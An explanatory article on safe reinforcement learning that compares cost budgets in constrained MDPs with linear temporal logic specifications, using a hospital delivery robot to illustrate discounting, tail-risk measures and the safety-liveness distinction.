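# Temporal-logic specifications and cost budgets as safety constraints in reinforcement learning

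## Two ways of stating a safety requirement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The reward describes the task but does not by itself keep the agent from behaving dangerously, so engineers who want to use agents in vehicles, factories or hospitals have to add safety requirements. Safe reinforcement learning is the field that studies how to do this. The two main ways to state a requirement are cost budgets and temporal-logic formulas. A cost budget assigns a number to every bad step and limits the total that the agent may accumulate on average. A temporal-logic formula specifies which sequences of events are acceptable.

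### Reward, and why a penalty is not enough

Suppose a robot carries medicines and meals around a hospital. At each step, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the robot's position, its battery charge, where people are standing. The robot picks an *action*, such as moving forward or turning, then receives a reward, say 1 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise, and enters a new state. The new state is partly random because wheels slip and people move. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The model assumes that nothing before the current state affects those probabilities, which matters because some safety rules concern the past.

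A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A run, or *trajectory*, is the sequence of states and actions in one life or episode, which for the hospital robot might be one shift. One policy can produce many different runs, and learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, which is the average over all of them. Most methods discount this total by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as a delivery now. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, but it also gives distant harm little weight, which is a drawback when the sum measures danger.

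Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something bad is the obvious way to add safety, but it fails if the bad action earns more than the penalty takes away. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Similarly, if a shortcut through the stairwell lets the hospital robot make one extra delivery, worth 1, and the penalty for using the stairwell is 0.5, the robot will take the shortcut every time. A penalty of 2 keeps it out, but if someone later raises the reward for urgent deliveries to 5, the robot will use the stairwell to make an extra one.

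*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper behind Safety Gym, explains that, in general, a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too severe a one may prevent the agent from learning anything. The paper's remedy is a cost budget, where the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the training algorithm raises the penalty until the agent meets it.

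Budgets solve the outbidding problem but not a subtler one. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a small example in which an agent has two routes to a goal. The direct route always passes through a bad state for exactly one step. The other route usually avoids bad states, but with probability p the agent slips into one and stays there forever. The designer wants to maximize the probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, so the second route is the right choice for any p below 1.

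If the goal has a reward of 1, each bad step has a penalty of r, and γ is 0.8, the direct route is worth 0.8 − r. An agent that slips on the slippery route incurs r at every later step, for a discounted total of 5r, so that route is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. When p is 0.1, the slippery route is worth more once r exceeds 0.16. When p is 0.3, its expected penalty is 1.5r, compared with r on the direct route, so no positive r makes it the better option, and raising r only makes the direct route, the wrong choice, more attractive. The problem is that the sum counts bad steps, while the designer cared only whether there were any. A budget on the same count would have the same problem, since the expected cost is still 1.5 on the slippery route and 1 on the direct one. Littman and colleagues point out that a bit of memory helps, so that only the first bad step incurs a penalty.

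### One rule written both ways

The rule "never enter the stairwell" can be stated either way. As a cost budget, it assigns a cost of 1 to every step in the stairwell and 0 to every other step, and limits the expected total to at most d. As a temporal-logic formula, it is G ¬stairwell, where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". A run violates the formula whether it spends one step in the stairwell or 500.

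Suppose the budget d is 0.1 per shift, without discounting. A robot that enters the stairwell for one step in every tenth shift uses exactly this budget, as does one that enters once in a thousand shifts and stays for a hundred steps. Both policies are within the limit, but both sometimes produce runs that violate the formula. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a limit on expected accumulated cost does not guarantee that every run stays within that limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any limit above zero misstates the aim where violations are unacceptable.

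Setting d to zero closes the gap for this rule, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. But Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a bound of zero may ruin the agent's performance at its task. According to *SB-TRPO*, existing methods in such settings either still violate the constraint or become safe but accomplish almost none of the task.

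### Six rules for a hospital robot

Staying out of a stairwell is about the easiest requirement there is. A hospital would want others, and they differ in kind:

- R1: never enter the stairwell.
- R2: do not enter the ward before disinfecting.
- R3: after a low-battery warning, reach the charger within 20 steps.
- R4: keep returning to the charger for ever.
- R5: keep total floor wear low.
- R6: passing people closer is worse.

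An observer can check R1 from the robot's current position. Checking R2 also requires a record of the disinfection, because whether the robot may go through the ward door depends on what it did earlier. R3 creates an obligation with a deadline when the warning sounds, so checking it requires a record of the warning and a count of the time left.

R4 is different because no finite recording of the robot could prove a breach. A robot that has stayed away from the charger for ten thousand steps might still go back. It is debatable whether R4 is a safety rule, but it belongs with the others because a robot whose battery runs out in a corridor blocks the corridor.

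No single step breaks R5. Every metre wears the floor a little and only the total matters, so a budget suits the rule well. R6 is a matter of degree, because passing at 30 centimetres is worse than passing at one metre. The rule doesn't specify how ten passes at one metre compare with a single pass at ten centimetres, and someone has to decide this before a machine can apply it.

### Three decisions that are easy to run together

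A claim such as "the robot is 99 per cent safe" leaves three decisions unstated: which runs count as bad, how to combine the badness of possible runs into one judgement of the policy, and how to enforce the resulting requirement on the agent.

Cost budgets and temporal-logic formulas define bad runs differently. A budget applies to the total cost of a run's steps, so a run can be slightly bad or very bad. A run as a whole either satisfies a formula or violates it. Gu and colleagues also collect other definitions of safety. Under one, an agent is safe if it never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe. Under another, it is safe if it can always get back from any state it visits, so that its errors are reversible.

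*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common constraints, which differ largely in how they combine runs. Three limit the expected value of the total cost, the number of steps in unsafe states, or the cost at each step. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The other three require the total cost or the cost at each step to stay below a threshold with probability one.

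Two imaginary policies show that the choice of measure can change which one counts as safer. The first robot enters the stairwell in one shift out of a hundred but stays there for 500 steps. The second enters in every shift and leaves after one step. The first robot is five times worse by expected steps in the stairwell per shift (5 against 1), but the second is a hundred times worse by the probability of entering at all (1 against 0.01).

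The probability of entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected undiscounted number of steps spent in such states, so a budget of 0.01 on that number guarantees entry in at most 1 per cent of runs. A limit on the probability does not guarantee the same limit on the expected number of steps, as the first robot shows. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a suitable cost limit can imply a limit on probability without being equivalent to it. It also expresses both requirements as the expectation of some function of the whole run, so part of the apparent contrast between expectation and probability lies in how a single run is scored. For a budget, the function adds up costs step by step, while for a probability it has one value if the run stayed safe throughout and another if it did not.

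Certainty is the strictest choice, and Wachi and colleagues observe that it usually increases safety but reduces reward. Each of these choices can be combined with any way of describing bad runs. For example, a designer can require that the total cost stay below d in 99 per cent of runs, or that a formula hold with certainty. Mostly by custom, budgets are paired with expectations and formulas with *satisfaction probability*, the probability that a run of the policy satisfies the formula.

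Phrases such as "with high probability" can also be misread. Under the safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, expected cost stays within its limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is a small number. This probability is over the randomness of learning and of the models sampled along the way, so 1 − 2δ is not the share of runs that are safe.

One way to enforce a safety requirement is to train the policy with a penalty that rises while the agent exceeds its limit. Another is to use a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces individual actions as the agent chooses them. Both methods have been used with both cost budgets and temporal-logic rules. For example, *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) enforces a cost budget with a shield that keeps the sampled actions safe in expectation. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement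 Learning* (2026) adds temporal-logic rules to PPO, a standard training algorithm, in a setting where the agent's cost is a weighted sum of several separate costs.

How strictly a constraint is enforced should depend on how serious a violation would be. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits on actions where a single violation is catastrophic, and softer penalties in simulation or where the constraint expresses a preference. It suggests using both, with penalties during training and a filter after deployment. This advice applies to temporal-logic specifications and cost budgets alike. If a shielded agent breaks fewer rules than a penalised one, that is evidence about sh shielding, but little evidence about whether temporal logic works better than cost budgets. A comparison of the two forms is therefore mainly about which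 runs each counts as bad and how each combines the badness of those runs.

### Where the two forms came from

Temporal logic entered computer science as a tool for checking programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) adapted an existing logic of tense to programs such as operating systems, which run indefinitely and so have no final output to check. He reduced the usual notions of correctness to two: invariance, where a property holds throughout the run, and eventuality, where one event guarantees that another will follow. R1 is an invariance. He mentioned that his general model covered programs that drive robots, but he set aside questions like those R3 raises, such as whether a response comes within 10 milliseconds. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2012) credits the paper with reviving program verification when many considered it hopeless. Pnueli won the 1996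 Turing Award for this work.

Cost budgets come from the theory of control under uncertainty. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave them a unified treatment. Routledge, its publisher, describes the setting as a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others, such as delays or losses, under set limits. A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with such extra costs and limits.

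Both ideas appeared in scattered machine learning papers before they caught on in the later 2010s. Fahiem Bacchus and colleagues used temporal logic to define rewards in 1996, and Peter Geibel wrote on reinforcement learning with constraints in 2006. Joshua Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimization, a method for training neural networks under cost limits, in 2017, and Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018. In 2019, Ray and colleagues called the constrained MDP the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning. The expected total remains the most popular constraint, and about half of the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues catalogue use it. It is popular partly because it has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so it fits easily into existing methods.

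## What a cost budget requires

A constrained MDP adds at least one cost function and one limit to the ordinary model. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d.

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the cost function c assigns each state-action pair a number, normally zero or more. As with reward, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over the policy's runs. The limit on the cost is d. If there are several cost functions, each has its own limit, and the policy has to stay within all of them.

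The discount factor for cost can differ from the one for reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that practitioners often set the cost factor higher because satisfying the constraint matters most to them. If the factors differ, though, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

Definitions also differ on whether the limit applies to each starting state or to an average over them. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, requires the expected cost to stay below the limit from every starting state. Wachi and colleagues also average over starting states, which is more lenient. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) compares such an average with a limit for each scenario, where an unsafe plan costs 1 and a safe plan costs 0. A planner could meet an average limit of 0.05 while choosing an unsafe plan every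 time in one scenario out of twenty. A hospital robot could likewise break a rule in every shift that starts with a crowded lobby, if such shifts are rare.

Among policies whose expected cost is below the limit d, cost has no influence on which is best. A policy with an expected cost just under d beats one with no cost if it earns slightly more reward. Ray and colleagues defend this feature by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer.

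### What a limit of 25 permits

In their Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues set d to 25. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, a step costs 1 if the robot acts unsafely and 0 otherwise, and the total is undiscounted. The robot may therefore act unsafely in up to 2.5 per cent of its steps on average. Safety Gym supplies only the costs, and designers choose the threshold, but other work has adopted 25, including the benchmarks in the software library *OmniSafe* (2023).

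Depending on the task, these steps can involve driving through a marked hazard, knocking over a fragile vase, touching a moving object or pressing the wrong button. The experiments combine all of these into a single cost of 0 or 1 per step, so touching a vase, colliding with a moving object, or doing both at once gives a cost of 1. In later tasks with simulated walking and running robots, each step above a speed threshold has a cost of 1, however far the robot exceeds it. In all these tasks, the budget of 25 is a number of steps, regardless of how bad each one is.

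The same limit is looser if the cost is discounted. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the limit d into a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ). For d = 25 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.25, ten times the undiscounted rate, because the weights of the 1,000 steps add up to about 100 instead of 1,000. A robot could behave perfectly for 138 steps and then do something unsafe in each of the remaining 862, and its discounted cost would still be just under 25.

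Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the implementations they tested use discounted costs to train their value functions, which estimate future reward and cost, but the evaluation uses undiscounted totals.

### Policies that meet the limit and look unsafe

Suppose one robot has a cost of exactly 25 in every episode, while a second has a cost of 1,000 in one episode in forty and zero in the rest. Both average 25, so both meet the limit, even though every step of the second robot's bad episodes is unsafe. An operator could plan around the first robot's constant cost, but would probably withdraw the second robot after its first bad episode.

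Trained policies show milder versions of this pattern. Tetteh and Fleming ran each of their policies for 100 episodes and compared the mean cost with the mean of the ten costliest episodes. In a task where a robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, constrained policy optimization had a mean cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but its ten costliest episodes averaged 139. In a box-pushing task, a different algorithm had a mean cost of 20, and its ten costliest episodes averaged 204.

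Tetteh and Fleming also report that, across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, the worst tenth had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. This is weaker evidence against constraining expected cost than it looks, because in eight of the nine combinations they list, the algorithm did not satisfy that constraint: its mean cost was also above the limit of 25.

Discounting creates a different loophole. With a cost discount of γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts as 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. If d is 0.05, a hospital robot may therefore enter the stairwell for one step in every shift, as long as it waits until step 299 or later, even though a designer might read 0.05 as "at most one shift in twenty." Raising the discount to 0.999 makes the same violation count as about 0.74. If episodes have a fixed length, the designer can drop the discount so that the violation counts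 in full.

A third oddity comes from a small CMDP that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use to motivate their shield. The agent chooses between a costly action and a safer one, there is no discounting, and d is 0.5. The best policy that meets the limit takes the costly action half the time, for an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. A run that includes the costly action can end above the limit, but the runs without it bring the average down. A classic shield, which blocks any unsafe action, and a method that tracks how much of the budget each run has left would both rule this policy out.

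The agent flips a coin because the action that uses more of the budget is worth taking, but taking it every time would exceed the limit. Never taking it would leave part of the budget unused, so the agent mixes the two to use exactly what the limit allows. Whether this is a defect depends on the rule. If a quick route wears the floor twice as much as a slow one, sending the robot along it on half its trips is a sensible way to keep total wear down (R5). But randomizing is a strange way to keep a robot out of a stairwell (R1), since the robot would go in one morning and stay out on another identical morning, and this would satisfy the specification.

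### Seven constraints and how they are related

The expected total is one of the seven constraints in the survey by Wachi and colleagues. In the table below, cₜ is the cost at step t, P is a probability over runs of the policy, and dₜ is a limit that may change from step to step.

| Constraint | What must hold | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | Average floor wear per shift stays below d |
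| State constraint | E[number of steps in unsafe states, discounted] ≤ d | Average time in the stairwell stays below d |
| Joint chance constraint | P(any step is in an unsafe state) ≤ d | At most 1 per cent of shifts include a visit to the stairwell |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | Average noise at 3 a.m. stays below the night limit |
| Almost-sure total | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 | No shift uses more than one battery charge |
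| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t | The robot never exceeds walking pace |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | The robot never exceeds a speed limit that drops at night |

"Almost sure" means "with probability one". Some of the seven are special cases of others. The state constraint is an expected-total constraint with a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and a fixed limit at each step is a special case of a limit that can vary.

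An almost-sure limit on the total cost is also an almost-sure limit on the cost of each step, with the remaining budget as the threshold. Suppose the limit is 10 without discounting and a run has already cost 7. The run stays within its limit at the next step exactly when that step costs no more than 3. The total stays within 10 if and only if every step passes this test. With discounting, the remaining budget at step t is (d − discounted cost so far) / γᵗ, and the argument is the same.

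Wachi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to expectations and conclude that the two constraints with changing per-step limits are the most general in their families. This conclusion relies on thresholds that a designer could not write down beforehand, because the remaining budget depends on what has happened in the run, and its average depends on the policy. Thresholds fixed in advance are stricter. A limit of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps guarantees a total of at most 10, but it excludes a robot that has a cost of 1 at one step and none at any other.

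Engineers can instead compute the threshold while the robot is running. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it from the remaining budget, the remaining time and information about the context, then adjusts any proposed action that would exceed it.

Even a constraint on each step may limit only expected cost. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs during learning has "zero constraint violation", under either cumulative or stepwise constraints. In both cases, this means that the policy's expected cost is within the threshold, so individual runs can still exceed it.

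### From expected visits to the probability of any visit

The joint chance constraint is the closest of the seven to a temporal-logic formula, because it depends only on whether a run ever enters an unsafe state. It is hard to solve directly, and Wachi and colleagues report that most work approximates it or adds assumptions. One standard approximation is a budget on the expected number of unsafe steps.

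As noted earlier, the probability of a visit never exceeds that number. The reason is that the probability of at least one of several events cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. Take the events "the robot is in the stairwell at step 1", "at step 2" and so on. The sum of their probabilities is the expected number of steps in the stairwell, so

P(any unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

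The expected number of unsafe steps equals the probability of any visit multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that have one. If a robot that enters the stairwell always needs 20 steps to get out, a budget of 0.01 steps per shift permits entry in only one shift in 2,000. That is safe but stricter than necessary if the hospital would accept one in 100, as it might. A designer who knows that each entry takes 20 steps could set the budget at 0.2.

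Conversely, a limit on the probability that a run contains an unsafe step also bounds the expected number of unsafe steps, but this bound grows with the length of the episode because the few unsafe runs can contain many unsafe steps. If at most 1 per cent of runs contain an unsafe step and each run has 1,000 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most 10.

If the cost is discounted, a budget no longer guarantees an equally low probability of violation. At γ = 0.99, the robot that enters the stairwell at step 300 of every shift has a discounted count of only 0.049, although its probability of entry is 1. A designer could compensate with a smaller limit, but to cover a violation at the end of a 1,000-step episode, the limit would have to be about 23,000 times smaller than the probability it is meant to guarantee. Wachi and colleagues therefore state their result only for an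 undiscounted cost.

### Constraints on the worst runs

Constraints on the tail, meaning the costliest runs, fall between constraints on the average cost and constraints that must hold with certainty. They commonly use one of two measures from finance. The *value at risk* at level ε is the smallest amount that the total cost exceeds in at most a fraction ε of runs. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average total cost of the costliest fraction ε of runs.

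The steady robot's value at risk and CVaR are both 25 at any level. At ε = 0.1, the erratic robot's value at risk is 0, because more than 90 per cent of its episodes cost nothing. Its CVaR is 250, because a quarter of its worst tenth of episodes cost 1,000 each. Both robots would therefore meet a limit of 25 on the value at risk, and the erratic one would look better, but it would fail the same limit on CVaR. Limiting the value at risk is equivalent to limiting the probability that an episode goes over budget, regardless of how far over it goes.

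Tail measures are difficult to estimate because they rest on few runs. At ε = 0.02, only two of every 100 runs contribute to the CVaR. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost, which every run helps to estimate. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that the total exceeds μ by λ or more is at most σ² / (σ² + λ²), whatever the shape of the distribution. Setting λ to d − μ and requiring the bound to be at most ε gives

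(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d.

At ε = 0.02 the factor on the left is 49, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a bell curve, about two would be enough. Tangri and Calliess argue against that assumption, which would have understated the true violation rate in two of their environments by factors of about 30,000 and two million.

The constraint is conservative by design. Any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the corresponding limit on CVaR, and any policy that satisfies that limit exceeds the budget in at most a fraction ε of runs. Neither implication holds in reverse.

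Tangri and Calliess tested their method with ε = 0.02 in three simulated environments, training it 30 times in each. In one environment, all the training runs settled at or below the permitted violation rate, and in each of the other two, 87 per cent did. For a CVaR method with a similar training procedure, the shares were 0, 87 and 53 per cent. The extra safety reduced reward in all three environments, for example from 123 to 81 in one where a four-legged robot has to run on a limited battery.

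Those results come from tasks where most runs have some cost. If nearly all runs have none, few of them provide any information about σ, and the method loses its statistical advantage. This happens with a rule such as R1 once the robot has learned to stay out of the stairwell, so the Cantelli bound is better suited to battery use or floor wear.

Even with a better measure of risk, an algorithm may still fail to find a policy that scores well on it. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint on the goal-and-hazards task, including two that used CVaR. None of the 17 policies they measured brought the average cost of the worst tenth within the limit of 25. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the worst tenth still averaged more than about 130. On simulated running tasks, several methods kept the worst tenth within the limit and still earned high rewards.

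Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference comes from how often an episode can be both safe and productive. That is plausible, but most of their results come from three training runs per task. The successes were also all on running tasks, so some other difference between running and navigation could be responsible.

### Which objections remain without the average

Removing the expectation from a cost budget shows which of the budget's problems the expectation causes. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) require that, with probability one, the accumulated cost never exceed the budget at any time. They point out that a car stops when its fuel runs out, even if it would have had enough on average. The cost is still a single number added up step by step, with refuelling counted as a negative cost.

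The erratic robot fails this constraint because some of its episodes cost 1,000. The coin-flipping policy also fails, as does a robot that breaks its limit only in rare kinds of shift. These objections are therefore about averaging over runs, and a designer can meet them without giving up scalar costs. They also apply to a temporal-logic formula that only has to hold with some probability, since a robot that must satisfy a formula in half its runs can also flip a coin. McMahan and Zhu note that limits on probability, like limits on expectation, typically require random policies, while their own constraint never does.

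The problem is harder to solve when the budget must hold on every run rather than on average. The agent has to remember its total cost so far, since a policy without that memory must either be too cautious or risk exceeding the budget. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. McMahan and Zhu show this by encoding the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Each step offers an item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. The difficulty arises when costs can add up to many different totals. With costs of 0 or 1 and a budget of 25, the agent only has to keep track of 26 totals, and their method is efficient.

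Learning algorithms can also aim to keep every episode within the budget. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the almost-sure constraint with a changing limit, reports the maximum episode cost as well as the average. On a Safety Gym task with a limit of 20, its algorithm stayed within the limit in every episode.

Applying the cost limit to every run, instead of to the average over runs, still allows late violations. A robot that enters the stairwell once, at step 300, in every run has a discounted cost of 0.049 each time, so it always meets a limit of 0.05. Discounting causes this problem, which can be fixed by removing the discount or bringing the discount factor close to 1.

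Other objections concern the sum itself. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the expected total treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest stretch of consecutive unsafe steps, averaged over runs. Twenty-five separate one-step brushes with the edge of a hazard have the same total as one unbroken crossing of 25 steps, so even certainty about the total would not distinguish them. A designer could address part of the objection by assigning 50 to a collision and 1 to a brush. But if every unsafe step looks the same when it happens, no per-step numbers will separate the crossing from the brushes.

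A limit on total undiscounted cost also cannot enforce the order of actions when each action has a fixed cost. Suppose the robot disinfects itself and then enters the ward during one shift, but does these in the opposite order during another. Both shifts have the same total cost, so no limit can permit the first and forbid the second. R2 can be enforced only if the cost of entering the ward depends on a record of whether the robot has already disinfected itself.

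## What a temporal-logic formula requires

A temporal-logic formula can express R2 directly because its truth depends on the order of events in a run. The standard language for such formulas is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which builds them from *atomic propositions*, or labels, which are basic statements such as "the robot is in the ward". A labelling function lists the propositions that are true in each state, so every run produces a sequence of labels, and a formula is true or false of the whole sequence.

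The standard definitions assume that a run never ends. In the following run of the hospital robot, *disinfect* means that the robot disinfects itself at that step, and *low* means that the low-battery warning sounds. From step 5 on, the robot stays at the charger forever.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | none | disinfect | ward | ward, low | none | charger |

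### The operators on a short run

LTL joins propositions with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds four temporal operators. Every formula has a truth value at each step, and a run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

| Operator | True at step t if | On the sample run, at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p is true at step t + 1 | X disinfect is true |
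| F p (eventually) | p is true at step t or some later step | F charger is true, because of step 5 |
| G p (always) | p is true at step t and every later step | G ¬stairwell is true |
| p U q (until) | q is true at step t or some later step, and p is true at every step from t until just before then | ¬ward U disinfect is true, because of steps 0 and 1 |

Only X and U are strictly necessary, since F p is shorthand for "true U p" and G p for ¬F ¬p.

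Operators can be nested, and their order matters. On the sample run, F ward is true at steps 0 to 3 but false at step 4, because the robot has left the ward and does not return. G F ward is therefore false, although the robot spent two steps there. G F charger is true, because at every step the robot is at the charger or will reach it later.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write three classic control tasks as temporal-logic formulas. Keeping a pole balanced is G up, and driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal. Swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G up. Reversing the operators to G F up would let the pendulum fall repeatedly, as long as it always came back up.

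### R1 to R4 as formulas

R1 is G ¬stairwell. The formula ¬ward U disinfect is too strong for R2, because the until operator also requires the robot to disinfect itself at some point. A robot that only carries meals between the kitchen and the lobby would violate the formula even if it never went near the ward.

The remedy is *weak until*, written W, where p W q means (p U q) ∨ G p. R2 then becomes ¬ward W disinfect, which a robot also satisfies by never entering the ward. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, call this operator "unless" and give an equivalent formula about the past. Applied to R2, it requires that whenever the robot is in the ward, it has disinfected itself at that step or earlier. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, instead uses U for the weak operator.

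This formula restricts only the first entry. After disinfecting once, the robot may leave the ward and come back as often as it likes. If the hospital wants a disinfection before every visit, the designer has to add

G( (ward ∧ X ¬ward) → X(¬ward W disinfect) ),

which applies the rule afresh each time the robot leaves.

R3 has a deadline, and LTL counts steps towards a deadline by nesting next operators. "Reach the charger within two steps" is

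charger ∨ X(charger ∨ X charger).

On the sample run, the warning sounds at step 3 and the robot reaches the charger at step 5, so this formula is true at step 3. With only one X, it would be false. Twenty nested X operators express "within 20 steps", which can be abbreviated to F≤20 charger, so R3 becomes G(low → F≤20 charger). Without nesting, the list of alternatives (charger ∨ X charger ∨ X X charger, and so on) would need 210 X operators.

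The deadline is measured in steps, so if engineers make the robot choose actions twice as often, 20 steps take half as long, and the formula needs 40 next operators to keep the same deadline in seconds. Signal temporal logic, a related language for real-valued measurements, has time bounds built in.

R4 is G F charger, which requires the robot to visit the charger infinitely often. The formula sets no limit on the time between visits, so the robot may stay away for ten million steps.

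### What a finite recording can show

In 1977 Leslie Lamport described a safety property informally as one where something bad never happens, and a liveness property as one where something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give definitions that refer only to a run's finite beginnings, or prefixes. Manna and Pnueli add the guarantee class, and Yang and colleagues use a fourth class, finitary formulas:

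- *Safety*: every run that violates the formula has a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy it.
- *Liveness*: every finite prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies the formula.
- *Guarantee*: every run that satisfies the formula has a finite prefix after which no continuation can violate it.
- *Finitary*: there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether it satisfies the formula.

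Negating a safety formula always gives a guarantee formula, and vice versa. For example, G ¬stairwell is a safety formula, and its negation, F stairwell, is a guarantee formula. F stairwell is also a liveness formula, so the guarantee and liveness classes overlap. The formula "at the charger now or at the next step" is finitary with H = 2.

The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee formulas. For such a formula, finitely many steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. Because each step has only finitely many possible combinations of labels, one horizon H is long enough for all runs. Yang and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about an unknown environment, finitary formulas are the only LTL formulas for which a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after finitely many steps.

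| Rule | Formula | Class | Evidence that proves a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | G ¬stairwell | Safety | One step in the stairwell |
| R2 | ¬ward W disinfect | Safety | One step in the ward with no disinfection so far |
| R3 | G(low → F≤20 charger) | Safety | A warning away from the charger, then 20 more steps away from it |
| R4 | G F charger | Liveness | None |

R3 requires the robot to reach the charger by a deadline, which makes it a safety formula. Without the deadline, it would be G(low → F charger), a liveness formula. None of the first three rules is finitary, because the robot could obey any of them for a million steps and break it on the next.

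R4 has no bad prefix, because any finite recording can continue with the robot driving to the charger and staying there. Nor can we confirm from a finite recording that the robot obeys R4, because it might later leave the charger and never return. Manna and Pnueli put such formulas in a further class, recurrence, which requires something good to happen infinitely many times.

The continuation that ends at the charger can be any sequence of labels, even one that this robot could not produce. If the battery dies in a corridor and nobody ever moves the robot, it will break R4, but the definitions of safety and liveness ignore such facts about the environment.

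Some formulas are neither safety nor liveness. The strong version of R2, ¬ward U disinfect, is equivalent to (¬ward W disinfect) ∧ F disinfect, which combines a safety formula with a liveness formula. Alpern and Schneider prove that any set of runs, such as those that satisfy a formula, is the intersection of a safety set and a liveness set. The safety set contains the runs whose every prefix can still be extended to a satisfying run. The liveness set contains the satisfying runs and every run that has a bad prefix.

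Separating safety from liveness is useful because they require different kinds of proof. To prove safety, an engineer shows that a condition holds at the start and that every action preserves it. To prove liveness, the engineer defines a measure of distance to the goal and shows that it keeps shrinking.

Safety formulas are common in practice. Dwyer and colleagues published a well-known collection of 55 specification patterns in 1998. Spot, a software tool for temporal logic and automata, classifies 37 of them as safety, 12 as recurrence and one as guarantee. The other five fall into mixed or less common classes.

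### When the run ends

Most reinforcement-learning tasks are episodic, so their runs are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study LTL on finite runs, which they call LTLf. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, but G means "at every step until the end" and F means "at some step before the run ends". X p is false at the last step whatever p is, because there is no next step.

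R1 and R2 keep their meaning under these definitions, but R4 does not. At the last step, F charger is true only if the robot is at the charger then, so a finite run satisfies G F charger exactly when it ends with the robot at the charger. A robot that recharged every hour but ended its shift in a corridor would violate the formula, while one that stayed away all day and returned at the last step would satisfy it. A designer who wants regular visits could bound the gaps between them, as in G F≤500 charger.

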